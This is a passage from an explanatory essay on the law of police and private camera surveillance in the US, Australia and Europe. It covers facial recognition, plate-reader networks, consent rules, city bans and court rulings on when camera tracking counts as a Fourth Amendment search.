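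By this reasoning, a shop that uses facial recognition for its own security can tell a detective that the thief on its recording is a man called Smith, and she can use the name without a warrant. But if she goes through the shop's recordings herself to trace Smith's visits over the past month, a court would have to decide whether the Fourth Amendment covers her search. The same is true of an officer who queries a business's cameras through Fusus.

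The law is less settled when software makes a match that nobody at the company checks. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged email attachments as copies of known child abuse images, but no employee opened the attachments. A federal appeals court held that the officer who opened them without a warrant went further than Google had. Two other appeals courts had already reached the opposite result in similar cases.

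A company's search can also count as a government search if the government is sufficiently involved. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed, but did not require, private railways to test workers for alcohol and drugs after certain accidents and rule violations. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests, made clear that it wanted them, and arranged to share the results. Many lower courts ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the private party was trying to help the police or had its own reasons.

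Answering a police request does not by itself make someone a police agent. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire*, officers asked a suspect's wife about his guns, and she fetched four and offered them to the officers. The Court held that she had not acted for the police. A homeowner who hands over a doorbell recording is in much the same position, because the recording already exists and the owner can refuse. A shopping centre that adds a suspect's face to its watchlist because detectives asked is probably an agent, at least if it has no reason of its own to look for that person.

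### Written consent in Illinois

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) regulates fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye or of "hand or face geometry". It excludes photographs and descriptions such as height or hair colour, so it does not cover a typed search for a man in a green jacket.

Before a company collects a face template, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once the purpose has been served or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The company may not sell the data.

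The act also limits what companies can give the police. A company may disclose biometric data only if the person consents, if the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person requested, if another law requires it, or if a court has issued a valid warrant or subpoena. A shop therefore cannot simply email a face template to a detective. It arguably cannot volunteer the name its software produced either, because the act covers information based on a template and used to identify someone. But the shop can hand over the ordinary video, which police can run through their own software. A subpoena usually requires less than probable cause, so this limit is also weaker than a warrant rule.

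People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees. According to a summary from the Illinois State Bar Association, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that they do not have to show that the violation harmed them. The case involved a 14-year-old on a school trip, whose thumbprint an amusement park had scanned for a season pass without telling him or his parent beforehand. The ruling matters for facial recognition because someone whose face a camera has secretly scanned can rarely point to a financial loss.

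Damages could become very large when a company scanned the same people repeatedly. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, whose employees scanned their fingerprints to use a company computer. The court held that every scan gave rise to a new claim, which by the company's estimate could have cost it more than $17 billion. The judges suggested that the legislature look at the problem, and in August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient.

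The Seventh Circuit's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) applied the amendment to lawsuits that were already under way. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. Under the old text, he could have recovered $7.5 million. He can now recover at most $5,000, unless his actual losses are higher. Companies with millions of customers still face huge claims. Young (2026) reported in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* that a class action against Apple could go ahead. The $32.5 billion equals $5,000 each for 6.5 million people.

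The act does not apply to state and local agencies, or to their contractors and agents "when working for" them. In September 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that Union Pacific could not use its government contracts to defeat claims by other truck drivers, because the exemption covers only what a company does in the course of government work (Bilyk, 2026, *Truck drivers’ class action against Union Pacific proceeds*). A supplier running facial recognition for Chicago's police would probably still be exempt, leaving people on the street to rely on the Fourth Amendment.

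### Rite Aid and unfair use

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies' use of facial recognition under its general power over unfair business practices, though it has no biometric privacy statute to enforce. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In December 2023 the FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 without telling customers. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations. The company rejected those about facial recognition in a press statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*.

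According to the FTC, Rite Aid told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and its watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were blurry stills or came from employees' phones. Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid had not asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, although the supplier expressly declined to vouch for it.

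In five days, the system matched one picture to customers more than 900 times, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another picture, which Bronx staff had uploaded, produced more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Employees followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families. One employee searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, according to CBS News's report on the complaint.

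The proposed order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms it had built from them. If the company later used another biometric security system, it would have to notify people it added to the database or acted against, investigate their complaints, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order is now mainly useful to other retailers as a guide to what the FTC considers unfair.

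The FTC's case was about careless use and the errors that followed. It did not establish that scanning every customer is unfair in itself, and an accurate system with clear signs and a short watchlist might well be allowed. Customers cannot bring such a case themselves under the federal act. The allegations also matter for policing, because they include staff calling officers to remove people because of false matches. An officer still needs reasonable suspicion to detain someone, but may not know that the shop's accusation began with a poor-quality image.

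### Bunnings and known offenders

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, kept a much shorter watchlist. Between 2018 and 2021 it scanned everyone who entered about 60 of its stores and compared them with a few hundred people it associated with theft, violence or other misconduct. Some of the watchlist pictures came from state police, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*. In the United States, a defendant might cite the police pictures to argue that the shop was acting for the police, although Bunnings clearly had its own reasons for keeping these people out.

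Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, ruled against Bunnings in 2024 over its use of facial recognition. The OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians’ privacy with facial recognition tool* says the system probably captured hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind accepted that Bunnings meant well and that the system might have been efficient, but she called it "the most intrusive option" and found it disproportionate.

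Bunnings appealed, and in February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal reversed the most important finding. Australian law normally requires consent to collect biometric information, but makes an exception if an organisation reasonably believes that the collection is necessary to deal with suspected unlawful activity affecting it. The law firm KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* explains that Bunnings only needed reasonable grounds to believe facial recognition was necessary, and did not have to prove that it was. The tribunal took "necessary" to mean more than helpful but less than essential, and considered whether the system worked, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

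The outcome depended heavily on how the tribunal defined the problem. The Commissioner had wanted to judge the system against all crime in the stores, including crime by first-time offenders, whom it could not recognise. The tribunal looked only at repeat offenders, and no other security measure could identify them at the door. The tribunal also gave weight to the size of the stores and their stock of axes and screwdrivers, which people can use as weapons. If a shop can define its problem as repeat offenders, facial recognition will nearly always look like the best answer, so the proportionality test has to be the main limit on its use.

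Bunnings lost on other points. On average, its software took 4.17 milliseconds to delete the data of people who did not match, but the tribunal held that this was still a "collection" because the purpose mattered, not the duration. The *Landeck* judgment similarly treated a failed attempt to unlock a phone as processing. The tribunal also found that Bunnings should have carried out a documented risk assessment, and that signs stating that surveillance "may include facial recognition" did not tell customers enough.

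The Commissioner did not appeal. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision* calls the ruling "a useful case study, rather than a green light". Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* expresses more concern. The next test is Kmart's case. Kmart used facial recognition to combat refund fraud. The Commissioner ruled against it in 2025, and the tribunal will hear its case in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Kmart should find it harder than Bunnings did to show that scanning everyone was proportionate, because refund fraud doesn't put people in danger.

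Even on a strict reading, the Australian exception is much weaker than a warrant, because the shop decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough and needs no outside approval before it switches the system on. Bunnings didn't find out whether its reasons were good enough until more than seven years after it started using its system.

### Clearview AI and photographs from the web

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media. A customer, usually a police force or security agency, uploads a picture, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. Most people in the database have never dealt with Clearview, and the company copied only public pictures. The cases against it therefore test whether someone who publishes a photograph gives up control over the template that software can make from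 it.

Regulators have mostly decided that companies may not collect people's photos from the internet to build facial recognition databases. An Australian tribunal held in 2023 that a photograph of a face becomes biometric information when someone uses it for automated identification, though it may not be in other contexts. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview, which built such a database, €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

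The British case has depended on jurisdiction. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its use of British residents' pictures. A tribunal overturned both in October 2023. As 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains, the judges accepted that the GDPR could apply to a company abroad, but thought it did not cover Clearview's activities because the company's customers were by then foreign police and security agencies, whose work lies outside EU law.

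In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. The exclusion does not cover private companies that process personal data, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The Upper Tribunal later gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to a 19 December update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). If the reversal stands, the lower tribunal must still hear Clearview's objections to the fine itself. Under the Upper Tribunal's approach, a supplier keeps its own duties even when all its customers are government agencies, which is almost the opposite of the Illinois exemption.

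Lawsuits under the Illinois act have restricted Clearview's business more than the fines have. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. It can still sell to police in other states. A federal judge approved a separate class settlement in 2025 that gave the people in the database a 23 percent stake in the company, because Clearview did not have enough cash to pay them. They will receive more if the company does well.

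### Doorbell cameras

Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, has repeatedly changed how police can ask its customers for video. It closed one request tool in January 2024, according to Blaze Media's *Ring drops feature allowing police to request doorbell camera footage from users*. In September 2025 it introduced another, Community Requests, in partnership with Axon, according to WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes* (2025). A month later Ring announced a connection to Flock, but it cancelled the plan in February 2026, before any customer's video had gone to Flock (Ring, 2026).

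Customers can ignore such a request, and police can then apply for a warrant. Amazon has also given police footage in emergencies without asking the owner, and said it did so 11 times in the first half of 2022. None of these arrangements gives the person filmed a say. They are mostly company policy, so Ring can change them again at any time.

Ring's Familiar Faces feature identifies people who come to the door. The digital rights group EFF points out that when an owner turns it on, it scans everyone who approaches, including children and delivery workers. Amazon (2025) told a US senator that the feature deletes data on unnamed faces after 30 days, and that owners control their own recordings. A delivery worker who wants a recording deleted therefore depends largely on the customer's goodwill. A Virginia resident filed a proposed class action over the feature in June 2026, according to TechRadar's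 *Ring faces class-action lawsuit over allegations of automatic facial recognition data storage* (2026).

Amazon says it lacks the technical means to give police a list of every camera that has detected a particular person, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon’s Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions*, but that could change. Ring's Search Party feature already looks for lost dogs across many neighbours' cameras, and EFF's *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* (2026) describes it as a preview of searches for people. If detectives asked Ring to run such a search for a suspect, *Skinner* suggests that Ring would be acting for the government, and the search would closely resemble the one in *Chatrie*. Detectives could avoid much of this difficulty by asking each homeowner for a recording, but that would take longer.

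### Whether passers-by can consent

Consent is workable when a company knows whom it is dealing with and can hand them a form, but even then people may not be free to refuse. The Illinois act lets an employer make signing the release a condition of the job. A tenant is in a similar position if the landlord installs a face scanner at the front door and no longer offers a key. The tenant's visitors don't sign a consent form at all. In 2019 a Brooklyn landlord dropped a plan for such a scanner after tenants objected, and New York City later required landlords to get tenants' consent before collecting data for electronic entry systems.

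Camera operators can't practically get written consent from people who walk past, because the software has to scan a face before it can tell whether that person has agreed to be scanned. European regulators already refuse to treat walking past a camera sign as consent, and someone collecting a prescription has little choice if every pharmacy in town has the same sign. Anyone on a watchlist of shoplifters would also refuse consent, which would make the watchlist useless.

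A strict consent rule therefore amounts to a ban on scanning passers-by. Ring apparently read the law that way, since it planned not to offer Familiar Faces in Illinois or Texas, according to Android Authority's *This new Ring camera feature is seriously creeping people out* (2025). A ban may be the right policy, but legislators who want one should defend it as a ban. Legislators who want to let shops recognise violent offenders need rules about who can go on a watchlist, how accurate the software must be and how people can get off the list. The rules also need to cover purpose, because Madison Square Garden's owner has used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, which has nothing to do with safety.

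A legislature could also adopt Illinois's rule on disclosure without its rule on consent. Shops could then scan faces for limited purposes but would need a court order before giving matches to the police. An exception for crimes against the shop itself would let shops report most thieves they catch on camera without waiting for an order, while still preventing police from using the cameras to look for everyone else.

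## The view that a warrant is too weak and some uses should be banned

Some critics want to ban certain tools, most often live facial recognition and increasingly plate readers too. Warrants, consent forms and watchlist criteria would all leave the cameras and software in use. *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2025), a factsheet from the campaign group MediaJustice, concludes that surveillance technologies "should be banned outright".

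### What a warrant does not stop

Ferguson thinks that querying a citywide camera network is a search, but he doubts that a warrant would protect people much. He imagines two students driving from a state that has criminalised abortion to a clinic in another state. Their phones, the car's navigation system, street cameras and plate readers all record the trip. Ferguson argues in *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination* that prosecutors could easily get the data that requires a warrant, because they would be investigating a "crime". It is doubtful that a state can punish conduct that was lawful where it happened. But Ferguson is right that a magistrate asks whether there is likely to be evidence of an offence, not whether the offence should exist.

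Ferguson describes warrants as "keys to access information, rather than barriers". Probable cause is a low standard, the police supply all the facts, and some magistrates are not lawyers. In The Record's interview *‘Your Data Will Be Used Against You’*, he said the magistrate who signed the *Chatrie* warrant had not been to law school.

Figures from Utah support the view that a warrant is too weak a safeguard. Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley studied about 33,000 applications in the state's electronic warrant system and found that judges approved about 98 percent of them, with a median review time of three minutes. The approval rate alone proves little, since officers who expect a refusal may not apply, but three minutes is a very short time for a judge to decide how far police may search a database of a whole city's movements.

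A warrant also comes too late to prevent collection, so the records are available to a hacker, a dishonest officer or a future government. Ferguson proposes a "tyrant test" and thinks nobody should sell or use surveillance technology that fails it. Fast deletion would meet much of this objection. New Hampshire's three-minute limit on keeping license plate records leaves a tyrant almost no history to search, but a tyrant could still load a list of dissidents and wait for alerts.

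Abolitionists also expect police to use systems bought to investigate murders and kidnappings for smaller offences. Maryland's legislature has already considered adding trespass to the list of crimes for which police may run face searches, and Hungary extended facial recognition to petty offences. A narrow statute can prevent this only until legislators broaden it.

Ferguson himself does not call for abolition. He wants stronger constitutional rules, new statutes, local control and attention to abolitionist warnings, and he accepts that the same data helps catch murderers and clear innocent people.

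### Hartzog and Selinger's case against facial recognition

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger made the best-known argument for a complete ban in a 2018 essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. People cannot leave their faces at home or easily change them. Governments and companies already hold huge numbers of named photographs, and cameras are already installed, so a city needs little more than software to use facial recognition. They also value what they call obscurity. Someone in a crowd is usually protected from strangers by the effort it would take to identify them, which facial recognition removes.

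They want an absolute prohibition, like the one in the treaty against landmines, rather than the usual approach of allowing good uses and punishing bad ones. A police force that builds a database to identify robbers from still images can later connect it to live cameras without building a new one. As the technology becomes cheap and familiar, they expect companies and police to keep pressing for wider use until the rules fail.

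The technical part of this argument is correct, since live and retrospective systems can compare faces with the same stored templates. The rest is a prediction about politics. Maryland allows searches from stills and bans live use in criminal investigations, and if that division lasts, a complete ban would give up useful searches for no benefit. The comparison with landmines is also weak, because a face search can identify a trafficked child, while landmines have almost no peaceful use.

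### San Francisco's ban

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its departments, including the police, to use facial recognition. The ordinance also covered information that others had obtained with the software, though it excused officers who received a result without asking for it. It did not bind businesses or federal agencies. The city had to amend it within months because many employees carried phones that unlock with facial recognition.

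Voters loosened the city's wider surveillance rules in March 2024. Proposition E let police try a new surveillance tool for a year without an approved policy, and made it easier for them to use drones and public cameras.

Two months later, The Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban. Police in Austin, Texas, which had adopted restrictions in 2020, had received results from at least 13 searches. The San Francisco ban seems to have stopped most searches, since five known requests in five years is very few for a large police force, although nobody can count the requests that officers made by telephone and never wrote down. Opponents of bans cite the cases in both cities as proof that bans do not work.

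### New Orleans and the private camera network

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that officers were using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*. The ban lasted until July 2022, when the council voted 4–2, during a surge in violent crime, to let police request face searches when investigating violent crimes, Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reported.

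Two weeks later the council added restrictions. The draft had required a judge to approve each request, but criminal court judges said they wanted to know more about the technology first, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The council removed the requirement and passed the rest 6–0. The ordinance still barred police from using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool".

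That same year a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, added live facial recognition to Project NOLA, his non-profit camera network. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that the network takes video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property, about 200 of which can recognise faces. The software compares passers-by with "hot lists" of around 250 people. Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime. On busy days the system produces hundreds of matches.

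For two years, police officers received these alerts on their phones without the public knowing, and the alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended them in April 2025, shortly before The Washington Post exposed the arrangement, because she thought they probably broke the ordinance. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, disagreed, pointing to a provision that lets police use a result if they neither requested it nor control the system. That defence is hard to accept, because Lagarde told Axios that officers had downloaded an app and signed up for the alerts (*New Orleans may be first U.S. city*, 2025). The abandoned rule on judicial approval might not have helped, since it covered only searches that police requested.

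Police continued to use the network after the suspension. Lagarde told NPR that he still ran searches for state and federal agencies and sent city police "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were looking for. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes records in which city officers were still emailing him photographs of suspects in November 2025. One officer asked for footage of a suspect carrying a particular bag before a robbery. The police department dismissed a complaint about the emails, saying that sending such requests was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley presumes that the practice continued after November but has no records to prove it.

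Lagarde also controlled some of what police could see. Biometric Update reported that he had cut off officers' live access to the ordinary cameras after misuse that raised concerns about victims' privacy, and that he restored it after meeting Kirkpatrick that November, while live face alerts stayed off. A city council has much less control over someone who owns his own cameras than over a police chief, whom it can overrule.

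Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the council considered formally authorising the arrangement, but that the sponsor withdrew the proposal in August 2025. Kirkpatrick would prefer a city-run system. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana fears that state or federal agencies would take over such a system, regardless of any city ordinance. She also thinks the city has "defaulted to a private model" by failing to prohibit police use of Project NOLA more clearly.

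### Cities that cancelled plate reader contracts

Plate readers have become the main target of local campaigns. The Institute for Justice, the law firm representing the two Norfolk residents, keeps a list of local governments that have cancelled or declined to renew plate reader contracts since the start of 2025. By 22 October 2026 it had 284 entries. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another supplier, but includes a few that cancelled before installing any (Institute for Justice, 2026). The true figure may be slightly lower, because the city of Newburgh, New York, appears twice.

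Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* uses a broader definition that includes suspensions, but covers only Flock. When TechSpot reported its figures, the tracker had recorded 214 cities and counties since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. In November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its Flock cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

These are still a small minority. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies in February. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) notes that some cities, such as Dunwoody, Georgia, have considered the same objections and kept their cameras.

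Few of the cancellations amount to a considered ban on plate readers. Residents often feared that immigration agents would use the data or had read about officers misusing it. Other cancellations were about money. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut", and Hewitt, Texas, lost its state funding. In late August, Texas governor Greg Abbott had stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida barred plate readers from state highways a few days later, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Both states have Republican governors, so opposition is no longer limited to liberal cities.

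Some councils went further than ending a contract. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and barred officials from installing new ones without the council's approval. Englewood, Colorado, cancelled its contract with Flock and rejected replacement cameras from Axon. Santa Cruz, California, first tried blocking searches related to immigration but still decided to end its contract, as Fortune (2026) reported in March.

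Cancellations can also spread, because a shared network loses value for the remaining police departments as other members leave. Richmond's mayor said the tool had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

Many councils were voting on the cameras for the first time. Soyfer, the Institute for Justice lawyer, told Falayi (2026), in *Inside Virginia’s city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests*, that police in many places had signed contracts without a council vote. In a training document, Flock advises police to talk about local crime rather than argue about whether the system is mass surveillance, because they won't convince opponents.

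### Lost searches, workarounds and repeal

The most obvious drawback of a ban is that police can no longer run the searches it covers. Flock says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year, according to Fortune (2026), although nobody knows how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. In New Orleans, Project NOLA says its cameras found two escaped prisoners within ten minutes of receiving their details from the state police, which led to one arrest. Kirkpatrick cited the escape when she asked the council for live alerts, Biometric Update reported.

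The escape is a good argument against a total ban but a poor one against a warrant rule, because police knew exactly whom they were looking for and could easily have shown a judge why. An exception for escaped prisoners and missing people would also be easy to write. Hartzog and Selinger would answer that the cameras, database and software must already be running for the exception to be useful, and that the system scans everyone else in the meantime.

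Bans also push some use elsewhere. San Francisco's officers turned to other agencies, and New Orleans relied on a private network. The town of Newburgh kept its plate readers after the neighbouring city of Newburgh voted to end its contract, so the town's cameras still record drivers who cross the boundary. Diaz (2026) reported in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* that some cities that leave Flock hire a competitor that privacy experts consider no better. A broader ban can close some of these gaps. Portland, Oregon, for example, also forbids businesses to use facial recognition in places open to the public. But a city cannot bind a neighbouring county, and broader wording would not have helped in San Francisco. The failure there was in enforcement, since the ordinance already covered results from other agencies.

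New Orleans is the clearest example of repeal, but Virginia also loosened its rules, replacing a 2021 restriction on local police use of facial recognition with a more permissive law the next year. In *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), the Security Industry Association, the trade body for surveillance companies, linked the New Orleans reversal to the city's murder rate. Whether councils pass or repeal bans depends on whether surveillance or crime is the bigger worry.

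A statute that requires a warrant can also be repealed, and New Orleans gave up judicial approval even faster than its ban. A warrant rule based on the Fourth Amendment is much harder to undo, because no council or legislature can repeal it. Removing the cameras also gives a city some protection against a later reversal, because a new council would have to find the money and publicly buy them again.

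### Uses that supporters of warrants would also prohibit

The Institute for Justice wants a warrant requirement for plate readers, not a general ban. Its lawyer Robert Frommer says that abuse will continue without a warrant requirement, in the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). The ACLU published a model law to regulate plate readers in February 2026, but in September one of its lawyers told a Senate subcommittee that the best protection was to ban them, according to the ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*. A group can sensibly seek a ban in one place and accept strict rules in another, but legislators offered both will usually choose the rules.

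There is more agreement about live facial recognition. Montana's warrant law also forbids continuous facial surveillance. Ted Lieu's Facial Recognition Act, which also had a warrant rule, would have banned police from using the software to track people through live or stored video, record who attends lawful protests or enforce immigration law. Stanley says even the police officers he talks to recognise that the public would not accept live facial recognition on the streets. London's police disagree, and the EU's partial ban allows it in a few serious cases.

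Exceptions can weaken these bans. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* would bar officers from using facial recognition to identify people at political rallies "except as provided in this chapter". That chapter would let them use it, with a lieutenant's approval, to locate someone in connection with any crime listed in a city ordinance.

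## How much camera tracking amounts to a search: the court decisions compared

Supporters of bans and supporters of warrants both believe that camera networks can intrude too far on privacy, even in public places. Most American judges who have considered such networks agree, but they disagree about how much tracking is too much. Their rulings since 2020 have covered cameras on planes, bridges, utility poles and street corners. One court thought four cameras on two bridges were too few to matter, while another thought that roughly fifty sightings of a car in a month went too far.

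### Planes over Baltimore

In 2020 Baltimore's police began photographing the city from planes with powerful cameras. Mark Davis, a federal trial judge in Virginia, described the programme in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) because his plate reader case depended heavily on it. The planes covered about 90 percent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day, taking roughly one picture a second. The contract required the pictures to be coarse, so a person or a car was only a blurred dot. After a shooting, however, analysts could find the dots at the scene and follow each one backwards and forwards in time. They could do this for 45 days, or longer if police needed the pictures in court.

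A community group called Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled for it by eight votes to seven. Baltimore had already ended the flights after mixed results, but it still had some of the pictures. The majority held that police conduct a search when they look at such pictures. It compared the programme to fitting everyone in the city with an ankle monitor, at least while they were outdoors in daylight.

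The planes could not film at night or in bad weather, so nobody's track was complete. The majority answered that people's routines are so regular that a few points are usually enough to identify them. Police could also identify the person behind a dot from other evidence, such as footage from street cameras the person had passed. Judge Wilkinson, who dissented, wanted courts to give cities more room to experiment with ways of reducing crime. Even the majority accepted that people expect some security cameras on city streets and that an officer may follow someone for a while.

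### Four cameras on bridges and one on a pole

The highest court in Massachusetts had considered a far smaller system a year earlier in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy*, the case of the suspected heroin dealer whose car police tracked across the two bridges to Cape Cod. It held that the four plate readers revealed too little about his life for their use to count as a search, since they showed when he crossed the bridges but not what he did on either side.

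The court said that in a closer case it would consider all the data that police had collected or could get about the driver, not only what prosecutors used at trial. Police therefore could not collect a year of sightings and avoid the rule by showing a jury only three. The court thought the cameras' locations mattered as well as their number, because a camera near a home or a place of worship reveals more than one beside a highway.

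During a drug and firearms investigation, federal agents used a single camera on a utility pole to record the front of a house in Springfield, Massachusetts, for about eight months. They could zoom in far enough to read license plates, watch live and search the recordings later. In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), all six judges of the federal appeals court in Boston agreed that prosecutors could use the evidence, but they split three to three on whether there had been a search. Three thought an eight-month record of everything in front of someone's home was a search, but allowed the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on an older decision. The other three thought this was the kind of ordinary security camera whose use *Carpenter* had not called into question.

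The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled in 2021 that pointing three cameras at a suspect's house for 18 months was not a search, though the judges worried about where that reasoning would lead.

The usual test works poorly for these pole cameras. Since *Carpenter*, judges have mostly asked whether police can follow "the whole" of a person's movements, which police came close to doing with the planes over Baltimore. A plate reader network records brief moments from many journeys. A pole camera records none of a person's journeys but almost everything that happens at one address, including who visits and at what hour. If courts consider only movements, they will miss much of what a camera outside a home can reveal.

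### Norfolk and the answer "not today"

Davis allowed the Norfolk lawsuit to go ahead in February 2025 because, if the two residents' claims were true, the city might be tracking all their movements. Experts for both sides then studied about four and a half months of the city's records from that year. The cameras had photographed Lee Schmidt's vehicle about 475 times (roughly 3.5 times a day) and Crystal Arrington's about 325 times (roughly 2.4 times a day). The city said these totals were too high because they included duplicates that one camera had taken seconds apart. The residents said the totals were too low because they left out partial plate readings. Davis assumed in the residents' favour that the totals were low, but relied mainly on the city's average of two or three full matches a day.

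Davis ruled for the city on 27 January 2026. He held that the residents could challenge the photographing and storage of their plates, which happened constantly, but not police queries, because nobody had looked up their plates outside the lawsuit. The city argued that photographs nobody looks at cannot track anyone. Davis thought the city would win on that argument but did not rely on it. He instead considered what the stored photographs could reveal if an officer queried them.

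Davis concluded that the cameras could reveal too little to amount to a search. The 176 cameras stand in 75 clusters, with as many as four at one junction, so the system can record a car at only 75 places in a city of 66 square miles. Davis compared this to laying a black sheet with 75 holes over every aerial photograph of Baltimore. The phone records in *Carpenter* contained 30 to 50 times as many locations a day. They also covered the whole day, whereas the Norfolk cameras did not consistently show where a trip began or ended or where the driver stopped. Schmidt and Arrington were among the 5 percent of drivers whose plates the cameras read most often.

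Davis also found that the kind of data differed. People carry their phones indoors, and the planes in Baltimore could follow a driver who got out and walked. Norfolk's system loses track of a driver as soon as the car leaves a camera's view. Davis did not think tracking had to follow someone on foot to be a search, because *Jones* had concerned only a car. But the tracker in *Jones*, unlike Norfolk's cameras, had reported continuously.

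The residents also argued that police could fill the gaps with other evidence, as Baltimore's police had done. One of the residents' experts had used traffic models to work out routes that a driver had probably taken. Davis replied that the more work police have to do to reconstruct a journey, the less the cameras themselves have captured. In Baltimore, the pictures already contained the full track, and police only had to identify the person. This is a fair distinction, but software could weaken it by filling in the likely route automatically, so that an officer sees a complete journey without doing the extra work.

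Davis wrote in a footnote that his answer of "not today" might change if, for example, cameras stood one block apart all along a street, since the case might then resemble *Jones*.

The comparison with 75 holes has the same weakness as the city's figure for the share of roads covered, because the holes are over the busiest places. Davis also assessed only the city's own cameras. Norfolk's police can use another 43 owned by others, and the city shares its data with police elsewhere in Virginia, who can combine it with their own. His point that the cameras rarely show where people stop is stronger, because a driver's destination usually reveals more about private life than the junctions on the way.

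The residents' appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026). The appeal is before the same court that decided the Baltimore case and split evenly over Okello Chatrie's phone data.

### Trial judges divide after Chatrie

*Chatrie* came out five months after Davis's opinion and weakened part of it. Davis had not worried that the cameras might reconstruct a single route or link a car to a single church, because he thought the constitutional problem was tracking all or nearly all of someone's movements. Justice Kagan then held that two hours of phone data were enough to count as a search. But Google's database contained nearly all of each user's movements, even though police asked for only two hours. The Supreme Court did not say that a database with large gaps deserves the same protection,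 so Davis's comparison of the two kinds of database may well still hold.

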